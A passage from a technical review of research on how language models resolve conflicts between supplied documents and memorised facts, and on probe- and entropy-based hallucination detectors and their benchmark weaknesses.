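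The effects of several heads aren't additive either. In the paragraph version, the memorised answer started with a probability of 0.03. Switching off the single most helpful component raised this to 0.12 and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later one, so a head that had lowered the probability of the memorised answer may then raise it.

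These results are consistent with two routes, but not with a fixed division into "memory heads" and "context heads". If a detector monitored a fixed list of context heads, strong activity in them could mean reliance on the document in one prompt and reliance on memory in another. Some heads are more consistent, and Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects only those whose effect has the same direction in every type of conflict. It runs the model once to record their outputs, then adds scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. Across six models, it usually steered answers better than earlier head-based methods. The evidence for the reversal comes from one small model and one kind of fact, so we don't know how common it is in larger models.

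### How one route can weaken the other

The scoring example assumes that recall adds 5 to the score for 1998 whatever the document says. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) show that a document can reduce this contribution. They studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each prompt contains a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asks about that fact, identifying the subject by name or with a picture. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact when nothing contradicted it.

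Models tended to answer from memory more often when they saw a picture than when they read a name. The gap was largest when Gemma-3-12B was asked which country a building is in. It answered from memory 2.2% of the time for named buildings and 83.0% for pictured ones. Many other gaps were small or absent, and Gemma-3-27B showed little difference on any kind of fact.

To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues blocked only the attention from the subject's tokens to the false statement. For named subjects, the model's preference moved sharply towards memory. When they repeated the block but reset the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens to their values from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared. Attention to the false statement must therefore normally weaken the feed-forward layers that enrich the subject. In the scoring example, the document would add 6 to the score for 2001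 and also reduce the 5 that recall gives to 1998.

When the subject is shown in a picture, the model needs more layers to identify it, and by then the false statement can no longer weaken recall. The causal tests cover three of the smaller models and the kinds of fact with the largest gaps. The result for named subjects probably applies to text-only models, but the study did not include any.

A document may weaken recall even when it doesn't contradict anything. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment on six models in which, in more than 60% of cases, an unrelated passage made them disregard the answer they had learned in training. A drop in recall therefore doesn't prove that the model has detected a contradiction. Memory can also override a document, either because copying heads lose information from it or because feed-forward layers add too much remembered information. A detector called ReDeEP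 looks for these two faults.

Making a model return to its memorised answer after it has started copying from the context seems to take a larger intervention than making it copy. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested this on three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They averaged the hidden states for sentences that state a false fact, did the same for sentences that only mention the false answer, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden state pushes the model towards either the context or its memory. A multiple of 3 was enough to make the models copy from a vague sentence. Restoring the memorised answer took a multiple of 30, worked only at the false answer's tokens, and often made the output less fluent.

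"Easier" here refers to the size and placement of the push, not its success rate. On PopQA, Gemma2-2B gave at most 34% copied answers with the small push and 66% memorised answers with the large one. The prompt also told the models to copy from the context whenever possible, which must have made recall harder to restore, but Yu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry without such an instruction.

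### Reading the conflict and changing its outcome

If documents and memory interact this much, the hidden state might carry a sign of the conflict before the model starts its answer. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for this sign. "Residual stream" is another name for the hidden state, viewed as a running total. For each question, they gave the model a passage that either supported or contradicted its closed-book answer, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then used a probe to predict from that state which kind of passage the model had read.

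On the swapped-name passages of NQ-Swap, the probe was about 90% accurate for Llama3-8B. It performed at chance in the earliest layers, began to improve around layer 8 and peaked around layer 14. A second probe, applied only to cases with a contradicting passage, predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. It peaked around layer 16. Zhao and colleagues take this order to mean that the model first detects the conflict and then settles it.

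That account is plausible, but probes alone can't establish it. The first probe's results also have a simpler possible explanation. In NQ-Swap, the contradicting passages are the edited ones, so the probe could score well by recognising clumsy edits instead of conflicts with the model's memory. Testing it on edited passages about facts the model never learned would help separate the two. Those passages contradict nothing in the model's memory, so a probe that detects conflict should not flag them.

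The timing does fit other evidence. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In all the model families they tested, the probabilities of the context's answer and the memorised answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found evidence that an internal signal controls whether a model answers from the context or from its own knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They then gave it pairs of prompts with the same false statement and question but opposite instructions, and copied attention outputs from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer to the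 other source. The answer entered the hidden state later, with layer 24 especially important, so the earlier layers seem to set which source to use before the model retrieves anything from it.

Minder and colleagues then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries this setting. A direction is a list of numbers u, of length 1, against which we can measure any hidden state h. The product u·h gives the amount of h that lies along u. The intervention replaces that amount with a chosen value c and leaves the rest of h alone:

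h_new = h − (u·h)u + cu

They set c to 6 to make the model answer from the context and to −6 to make it answer from memory. Suppose the prompt claims that Paris is in England and asks where Paris is. Changing the hidden state's component along u from, say, 2 to 6 should produce "England", and changing it to −6 should produce "France". They counted a question as correct only if both settings gave the right answer. With no written instruction in the prompt, this method got 83% of questions correct, compared with 95% when the trained model received written instructions instead.

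The direction also worked in a version of Llama without the extra training, where it succeeded on 73% of questions, well above the rate for the written instructions. On the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, it failed completely unless the prompt included worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because changing the signal changes the answer. But the direction u came from prompts that told the model which source to use, so it may mainly represent an instruction. The value along u may not always move towards memory when a model drifts from a document it was supposed to follow. Zhao and colleagues' second probe also peaked at layer 16, in a closely related model, but neither study tested whether that probe and u pick up the same signal.

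Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, suggest that the choice of source builds up over several layers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features (about 131,000 per layer here), only a few of which are active at once. In cases where a model had ignored an altered passage, they boosted features linked to following the passage. In Gemma-2-9B, boosting eight features together worked better than boosting any one of them, and the eight included features from layers before the most influential one. On average, the method improved accuracy by 18% over the best earlier approach, which boosts many more features. These results are compatible with the finding of a single direction, since several layers could build up a setting that is fully present in one later layer.

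Models may also settle some conflicts without any general mechanism for handling them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models that learned two incompatible facts in training. It traces these conflicts to the last few layers and tentatively suggests that the answer comes from whichever stored fact the prompt activates most strongly. The scoring example works the same way, since a score of 6 beats a score of 5 even if no part of the calculation represents the disagreement between the two sources.

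### Three things a hidden state might encode

A probe that does well in these experiments could be reading any of three things: that a conflict exists, which source is winning, or that the answer being written is unsupported by the document. The founding-date example shows how they come apart:

| Document | Memory | Answer | Conflict? | Source used | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1998 | 2001 | Yes | Document | Yes |
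| 2001 | 1998 | 1998 | Yes | Memory | No |
| 1998 | 1998 | 1998 | No | Either or both | Yes |
| No date | 1998 | 1998 | No | Memory | No |
| Founded 1998, went public 2004 | 1998 | 2004 | No | Document | No |

A perfect conflict detector would flag the faithful first answer and miss the last two, which are unfaithful. A perfect detector of the answer's source would do better but still miss the last answer, where the model copied the wrong date from the right document. That mistake resembles the one in RAGTruth's ultrasound answer.

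Zhao and colleagues' first probe concerns whether a conflict exists. Their second probe and Minder and colleagues' direction concern which source the model follows. When the passage contradicts memory and the model gives one of the two expected answers, the passage supports the answer exactly when the model took it from the passage. A probe trained on such cases could therefore appear to detect unsupported answers when it had only learned to recognise that the model was using memory.

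Detecting that a model is relying on memory doesn't show whether the memory is right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied closed-book errors, some of which come from strong but misleading associations. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city. In Llama-3-8B, such errors followed much the same recall process as correct answers, and existing detectors separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.48–0.69, compared with 0.86–0.93 for errors without a strong association behind them. The model's hidden states seem to reflect whether it is recalling something much more than whether what it recalls is true. The experiments involved no documents, so they don't show whether a hidden state can encode a lack of support from a document.

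In their written answers, too, models of the time were good at recognising that a conflict existed but had difficulty identifying which information conflicted, according to *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023).

To show that a hidden state encodes lack of support, researchers would need a probe that flags the answer 2004 when the model copies it from the wrong part of the document, and accepts the answer 1998 when the model remembers it and the document confirms it. None of these experiments tested a probe on both cases.

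## What do internal signals of doubt measure?

Most detectors that use a model's internals look for signs of doubt, not for whether the documents support the answer. A doubt signal measures either how uncertain the model is about its answer or how closely its hidden states resemble those that accompanied earlier mistakes. The errors it can detect depend on how researchers built it and what they counted as a mistake.

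### Token probability and semantic entropy

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product over tokens into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so longer answers tend to have a lower sum. Ten tokens at a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which looks more doubtful than a single token at 0.5. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens reverses that order. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

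Entropy also takes account of the words that the model did not choose. For the next token it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "Google was founded in" the model gives 0.90 to 1998, 0.08 to 2001 and 0.02 to one other year. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.38. An even split between two years would give 0.69, and complete certainty would give 0.

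Both measures confuse doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, even though 90% of the probability belongs to one meaning. Semantic entropy corrects for this in three steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
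2. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the answers in both directions with the question attached. If each answer follows from the other, they go into the same cluster.
3. The software adds up the probabilities within each cluster c and computes the entropy over clusters, SE = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x).

In the Paris example, the clusters have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. When Kuhn and colleagues checked the clustering model against 300 hand-labelled generations, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 95.5% on questions that come with a passage (CoQA). Fewer than 20 samples were often enough, but that is still a lot of computation for a busy product. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same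 performance.

Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call these confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. They treat it as a different problem when a model repeats an error because its training data were wrong, and Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. If all ten samples give the same year for Google's founding, the semantic entropy is 0, whether that year is 1998, which is correct, or 2004.

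Once trained, a semantic entropy probe estimates semantic entropy without repeated sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) computed semantic entropy for a set of training questions, divided the results into high and low, and trained a linear probe to predict the category from the model's hidden state. The probe can even use the hidden state from just before the first word of the answer. It is easier to build because training requires no reference answers. However, it predicts how much the model's answers vary in meaning, so even a perfect probe would give a low score to a mistake that the model always makes.

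### Probes trained on true and false statements

A supervised probe is trained to predict truth directly, using examples that people or software have labelled. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced one such probe, SAPLMA, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and later studies often use it as a baseline. They assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by taking a value from another row of the same table, producing claims such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to a model, recorded the hidden state at one of five layers and used these states to train a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

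The network was trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. Half of the statements were true, and its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b. The same kind of network reached only 54% when it used text representations from BERT, an older language model. Asking OPT-6.7b whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples, also gave about 54%. The hidden states must have contained information about truth that did not appear in the model's answers.

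Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model might write something its hidden state marks as false because it commits to one word at a time. An early word can leave no easy way to finish the sentence truthfully. After "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 added "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The mistake may be detectable by the end of the sentence, after the model has already written it.

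These probes may depend heavily on how a statement is phrased. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests SAPLMA and other probes on transformed versions of the statements, and concludes that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. Azaria and Mitchell also deliberately limit SAPLMA to judging whether an output is true regardless of any input. They explain that most work on hallucination instead judges an output against a given input, such as an article.

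Some internal signals measure familiarity instead of truth. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions in the hidden state that correspond to whether an entity, such as a person, is familiar to the model. These directions help determine whether the model tries to answer or abstains. But a model can give many correct facts about a person and still be wrong about that person's spouse.

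### Invented names and dates in long answers

SAPLMA classifies each statement as a whole, but a real answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained a probe to score every token as the model writes. It targets entities such as names, dates, places and citations.

Obeso and colleagues got their labels from the web. They used about 25,000 prompts on subjects such as virology, famous people and landmark court cases to collect long, detailed answers, and added trivia questions to collect short ones.

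Five models together wrote about 22,000 long answers and 3,000 short ones. For the long answers, Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels both count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can be mislabeled. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

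The basic probe is linear and gives each token a score pᵢ from its hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in s)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −log p if the label y is 1 (hallucinated) and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. The first sum covers every token, with a weight aᵢ of 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers every labelled stretch of text s, but uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

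The second part is included because a labelled stretch is often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. If the four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the first part gives a penalty of 6.3 before weighting, mostly for low scores on correct tokens. The second part gives only 0.1, because one token has a high score. Training starts with ω at 0 and raises it to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one.

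Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model. These are the AUROC results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
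| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

(Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words.)

The probes have their clearest advantage on long answers. On short ones, simpler methods can be just as good. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe scored 0.92. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, so good results on trivia do not guarantee good results on a legal memo.

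Even the best probe is not reliable enough for most products. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the version with adapters detected 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B in the middle of an answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". The model became more accurate on the questions it still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of its correct answers.

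All these labels record whether a claim is true of the world, not whether it agrees with a supplied text. Suppose a filing dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model reports 1998. A web search supports 1998, so these labels would teach the probe to give the contradiction a low score and the faithful answer, 2001, a high one. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly target contradictions with source material. They suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness, since the probes also work on mathematics without having been trained on it, but detecting correctness is different from checking a claim against a document.

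Another of their results makes "doubt" a questionable name for what the probes measure. A probe attached to one model usually worked almost as well on text written by another, with AUROC only 0.02–0.04 lower. The reading model has no access to the writing model's hidden states, so its probe can't be detecting the writing model's doubt and must be using the reading model's own knowledge or cues in the text. The probes did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues attribute this to the reading model's knowledge, since a small model may not know enough to confirm what a large one gets right.

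### Wrong answers with strong associations

Cheang and colleagues found that detectors perform poorly on errors based on strong associations. They used questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of these questions correctly and 8,787 incorrectly.

To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because it depended on what the model had learned about that person. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Only 1,406 errors, or 16%, were associated. The AUROC results for LLaMA-3-8B differ sharply between the two groups:

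| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The researchers trained a separate probe for each group, using 1,000 errors of the relevant kind and 1,000 correct answers, so a shortage of examples does not explain the low scores for associated errors. Results were similar for Mistral-7B, where the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on the other group.

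Associated errors are also more common on the questions users are more likely to ask. For the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones. For the people with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. These detectors would therefore score better on a benchmark full of obscure people than on questions about famous ones.

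The argument is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues report that associated errors and correct answers both depend on a strong flow of information from the subject, but they had defined associated errors by that dependence. They concede that this result is expected, but point out that they also disrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, which they had not used for labelling, and that both mattered as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

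That reply only partly answers the objection. The subject's hidden state affects the answer mainly through attention, so disrupting the hidden state is similar to blocking attention. The cut-off also selects errors that resemble correct answers on one internal measure, while the correct answers include some that fall below it. This could make associated errors look harder to separate from correct answers than they would under a more neutral sorting. The objection applies less to the detection results, because the sorting did not prevent the hidden states from carrying a separate sign of falsehood. If they carry one, these probes recovered little of it.

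### Confident errors on facts the model knows

An associated error may reflect a false belief. Other errors occur even though the model can give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) call the confident ones CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then changed the surrounding prompt, for example by having a child ask for help with a school project. Of the resulting errors, 10–40% had certainty above the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers.

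*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a related paper, used more ordinary prompts. It counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer in all six attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it said Arctic fox when the prompt also told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Across models and prompts, about 4–14% of known facts produced errors like this, and 9–43% of those errors came with high certainty.

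Some confident errors will occur unless certainty separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so whether the same errors persist across prompts is more informative than whether any exist. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 25.7% on average, compared with 5.1% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its certainty less useful for detecting errors. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-trained version had a certainty of at least 0.9.

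Linear probes handled these cases better than methods based on certainty. When used to decide whether a model should abstain, the certainty-based methods did well on errors overall but much worse on the confident ones, while the probes' performance dropped only slightly. Cheang and colleagues got poor results from probes, perhaps because they tested a different kind of error. In *HACK* the model has the correct answer stored, so its hidden state may hold traces of two competing answers. Adding a vector that pushed hidden states towards those of correct answers fixed 13–21% of errors on known facts but only 5–7% on unknown ones. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the model may have had only the wrong answer. No experiment here compares the two kinds of error directly, so this explanation is a guess.

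### What the benchmarks give away

A detection method can also score high because of how the test is built. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. They report that in four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. As a control, they compared the wording of answers with the reference answers, without using a model's internals. This comparison gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark.

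The most convincing evidence comes from the paper's own probe, DRIFT, which uses the change in hidden states from one layer to another. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval as published, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers. The leaked answers don't inflate every method's score, though. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on the published version, and most other methods also scored close to chance.

On HaluBench, which they classify as a dataset of freely written answers, SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.91. Their SAPLMA is a simplified linear version of the original network. Even here the text-only control reached 0.77, so the wording alone still helps predict the label. DRIFT also transferred poorly. In a separate test, a version trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that dataset but 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five.

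The paper overstates some of its negative results. It describes semantic entropy probes as close to chance on HaluBench, but they score 0.67 in its main table. It also says every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is labeled for faithfulness to documents, but the same table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. SAPLMA scored 0.46 on RAGTruth, consistent with the wider failure of such detectors on RAG datasets.

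A probe might beat guessing yet add no information beyond the visible output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how adding a hidden-state probe changed the AUROC of a baseline that combines the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities and agreement across repeated samples.

In the first of two cybersecurity tasks, a model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. The second task used multiple-choice questions.

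| Task and model | Output and prompt | Hidden states alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

On the recall task, hidden states seem to perform well alone but add at most 0.004 to the baseline, even after the researchers improved how they extracted the signal from Qwen. Hidden states add more on multiple choice, but Llama's gain of 0.060 shrinks to 0.039 when the baseline also includes the explanation Llama writes with its choice, so some of what seemed to be internal information was also available in the text.

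In the recall test, a classifier that saw only the catalogue numbers already reached 0.98 for Qwen. The same number could appear in both training and test data, so this baseline may have learned which numbers are fake, which would not help with a number it had never seen. A wrong number that happens to exist also counts as correct. The multiple-choice result is probably a better guide. There, the hidden states add some information, but much less than their standalone scores suggest.

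### What it means to "know what it doesn't know"

The common claim that a language model knows what it doesn't know means, in its weakest sense, that someone can predict the model's errors from its hidden states. SAPLMA and Obeso and colleagues' probes support this weak claim, within the limits of their test data. But some of the knowledge may come from the labels used to train the probes, and a probe on a different model can predict the errors nearly as well.

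A more demanding sense requires the model's own behaviour to depend on the signal. The known-entity directions meet this requirement because they influence whether a model answers or abstains. Cheang and colleagues tried to strengthen such behaviour by training LLaMA to refuse questions it had got wrong while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to associated errors only to 33%. A model can apparently learn to act on unfamiliarity, though not very precisely.

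The strongest kind of doubt signal would indicate that the particular answer the model is giving is false. Some evidence supports such a signal when the model also stores the right answer, as in *HACK*, but little does when a wrong answer comes from a strong association. A low doubt score for "1998" as the year Google was founded mostly indicates that the model has a settled answer.

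## Why do signals of doubt miss contradictions with a document?

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, but it does not record which answer holds most of the probability. Suppose a filing dates Google's founding to 2001, the model remembers 1998, and no other year gets any probability. If the model gives 95% to 2001 and 5% to 1998, the entropy is

−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) = 0.29 bits.

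(Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. Natural logarithms would give 0.20.) If the model instead gives 95% to 1998 and 5% to 2001, the likely answer contradicts the filing, but the entropy is still 0.29 bits because the formula uses only the probabilities. Five equally likely guesses would give 2.32 bits. Entropy can therefore separate a model that is guessing from one that has settled on a year, but it can't show whether that year came from the filing.

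Related measures have the same limitation. The probability of the chosen answer is 95% whether or not it contradicts the document, and semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on what the answers in them mean. If a model gives 1998 a probability of 95%, ten sampled answers will all be 1998 about 60% of the time, and the estimated semantic entropy will then be 0.

A detector could catch an evenly balanced conflict, which is an exception. A 50–50 split has 1 bit of entropy, and ten samples would almost always include both years. But the model's answer would be faithful half the time, so the detector would flag faithful answers as often as contradictions.

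This argument shows only that entropy can miss contradictions. If models usually split their probability 95–5 between answers when they followed a document and 60–40 (0.97 bits) when they contradicted it, entropy would separate the two cases well. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest a weak tendency of this kind in T5, whose confidence fell somewhat more often than chance when it answered from memory and contradicted an altered passage.

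Comparing entropy before and after the model reads the document doesn't solve the problem. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five rules for how an uncertainty score should change when a correct document is added to the prompt. For example, uncertainty should rise if the model keeps an answer that the document contradicts, and fall if the model replaces a wrong answer with the document's.

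In their example, a model's initial answer is that Manchester United play at Wembley, and it then reads that they play at Old Trafford. Suppose it gave Wembley 99% and Old Trafford 1% before reading, which is an entropy of 0.08 bits. Afterwards it might give Wembley 95% and Old Trafford 5%, or the reverse. The entropy rises to 0.29 bits either way, so entropy alone can't satisfy the rules, which require a rise if the model keeps Wembley and a fall if it switches to Old Trafford.

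Soudani and colleagues found that existing methods, including semantic entropy, satisfied only two of the five rules and usually broke the other three. One of their two tests is less precise than the rules because it counts any unchanged wrong answer as a contradiction without checking the retrieved document. The rules depend on how the answer relates to the document, and a correction based on them improved the AUROC of existing methods.

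### Testing detectors on both kinds of error

Hajji and colleagues compared detectors on errors of memory and errors involving a document. Much of their material on documents comes from FaithEval, which Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, built in three parts:

- About 2,400 unanswerable questions. A language model rewrote each passage to remove the answer. One passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled or used public transport in 2015, but the question asks about 2009.
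- About 1,500 questions with inconsistent passages. A language model wrote a second version of each passage to support an invented answer, and the prompt contains both versions. The correct response is to report a conflict.
- About 1,000 school science questions with counterfactual passages. Each passage supports a wrong option, for example by claiming that wood is magnetic, and the correct response is to choose that option.

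The counterfactual part comes closest to testing contradictions with a clear document. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of its questions correctly with no passage. When given the counterfactual passage and told to use only the information in it, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People did so 95% of the time on a sample. Given GPT-4o's high score without a passage, many of its errors probably came from memory overriding the passage. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

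Hajji and colleagues tested six open models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo, Falcon-10B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For errors of memory, they used two HalluLens question sets, one about Wikipedia facts and one about things that do not exist. For errors involving a document, they used the inconsistent and counterfactual parts of FaithEval and the unanswerable questions from SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension dataset. The sampling-based detectors, such as semantic entropy, compared ten answers to each question.

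Their own detectors are versions of RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), which Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced earlier in 2025. It relies on an observation that certain attention heads give less weight to the preceding token when a model is about to make a mistake. RAUQ needs only one answer and works in three steps:

1. In each layer, it selects the head that gives the most weight, on average, to the immediately preceding token.
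2. It gives each token t a confidence

   cₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) aₜ cₜ₋₁,

   where pₜ is the token's probability, aₜ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, cₜ₋₁ is that token's confidence, and α is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. It averages −log cₜ over the answer and reports the highest average from any layer.

Suppose α is 0.5, a token has a probability of 0.9 and the preceding token has a confidence of 0.8. If the attention weight is 0.6, the token's confidence is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.69. If the weight is only 0.1, the confidence is 0.49. RAUQ can therefore assign low confidence to a token even when the model gave it a high probability.

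Hajji and colleagues' main variant replaces aₜ with the average attention to all the input tokens, on the theory that a model that attends little to a document is relying on memory. Another variant averages over all earlier tokens, including those of the answer.

On errors of memory, semantic entropy did better than every other method. On errors involving a document, the sampling-based methods did poorly, and the variants that average attention over the input or over all earlier tokens did best. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on FaithEval's inconsistent passages:

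| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.50 |
| Average token entropy | 0.51 |
| Original RAUQ | 0.71 |
| RAUQ with attention to all earlier tokens | 0.72 |
| RAUQ with attention to the input | 0.72 |

The poor result for semantic entropy fits the formal argument. Hajji and colleagues conclude that a model given contradictory input tends to repeat one answer instead of varying it. But the table gives little evidence that attention to the document helps. The original RAUQ uses only attention to the preceding token and already scores 0.71. The researchers also chose α from nine values to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks, while perplexity and entropy have no setting to tune, so a difference of 0.01 between the versions of RAUQ means little.

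The formula gives a further reason for doubt. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so their average over m input tokens can't exceed 1/m, which is 0.002 for an input of 500 tokens. The second term is then close to zero, which leaves cₜ close to α pₜ. The negative logarithm of α pₜ is −log pₜ plus a constant, so this variant should rank answers much as perplexity does. Yet the variant scores 0.72, while perplexity scores 0.50.

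Answer length might account for the gap. The first token of an answer has no earlier answer token to draw on. If its confidence is just its probability, only later tokens add the constant −log α, so longer answers look more doubtful. Under FaithEval's prompt, the right response to an inconsistent passage is the single word "conflict", so length could help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Reporting results for answers of equal length would test this guess. Hajji and colleagues themselves attribute the near-identical scores of the input and all-token variants to generally low attention values.

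The tests also mix different failures. A model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question adds something the document doesn't say. When passages are inconsistent, a model that picks one answer agrees with one passage and contradicts the other. Only the counterfactual questions have a document that gives one clear answer, and the reported results for document errors combine them with the other types.

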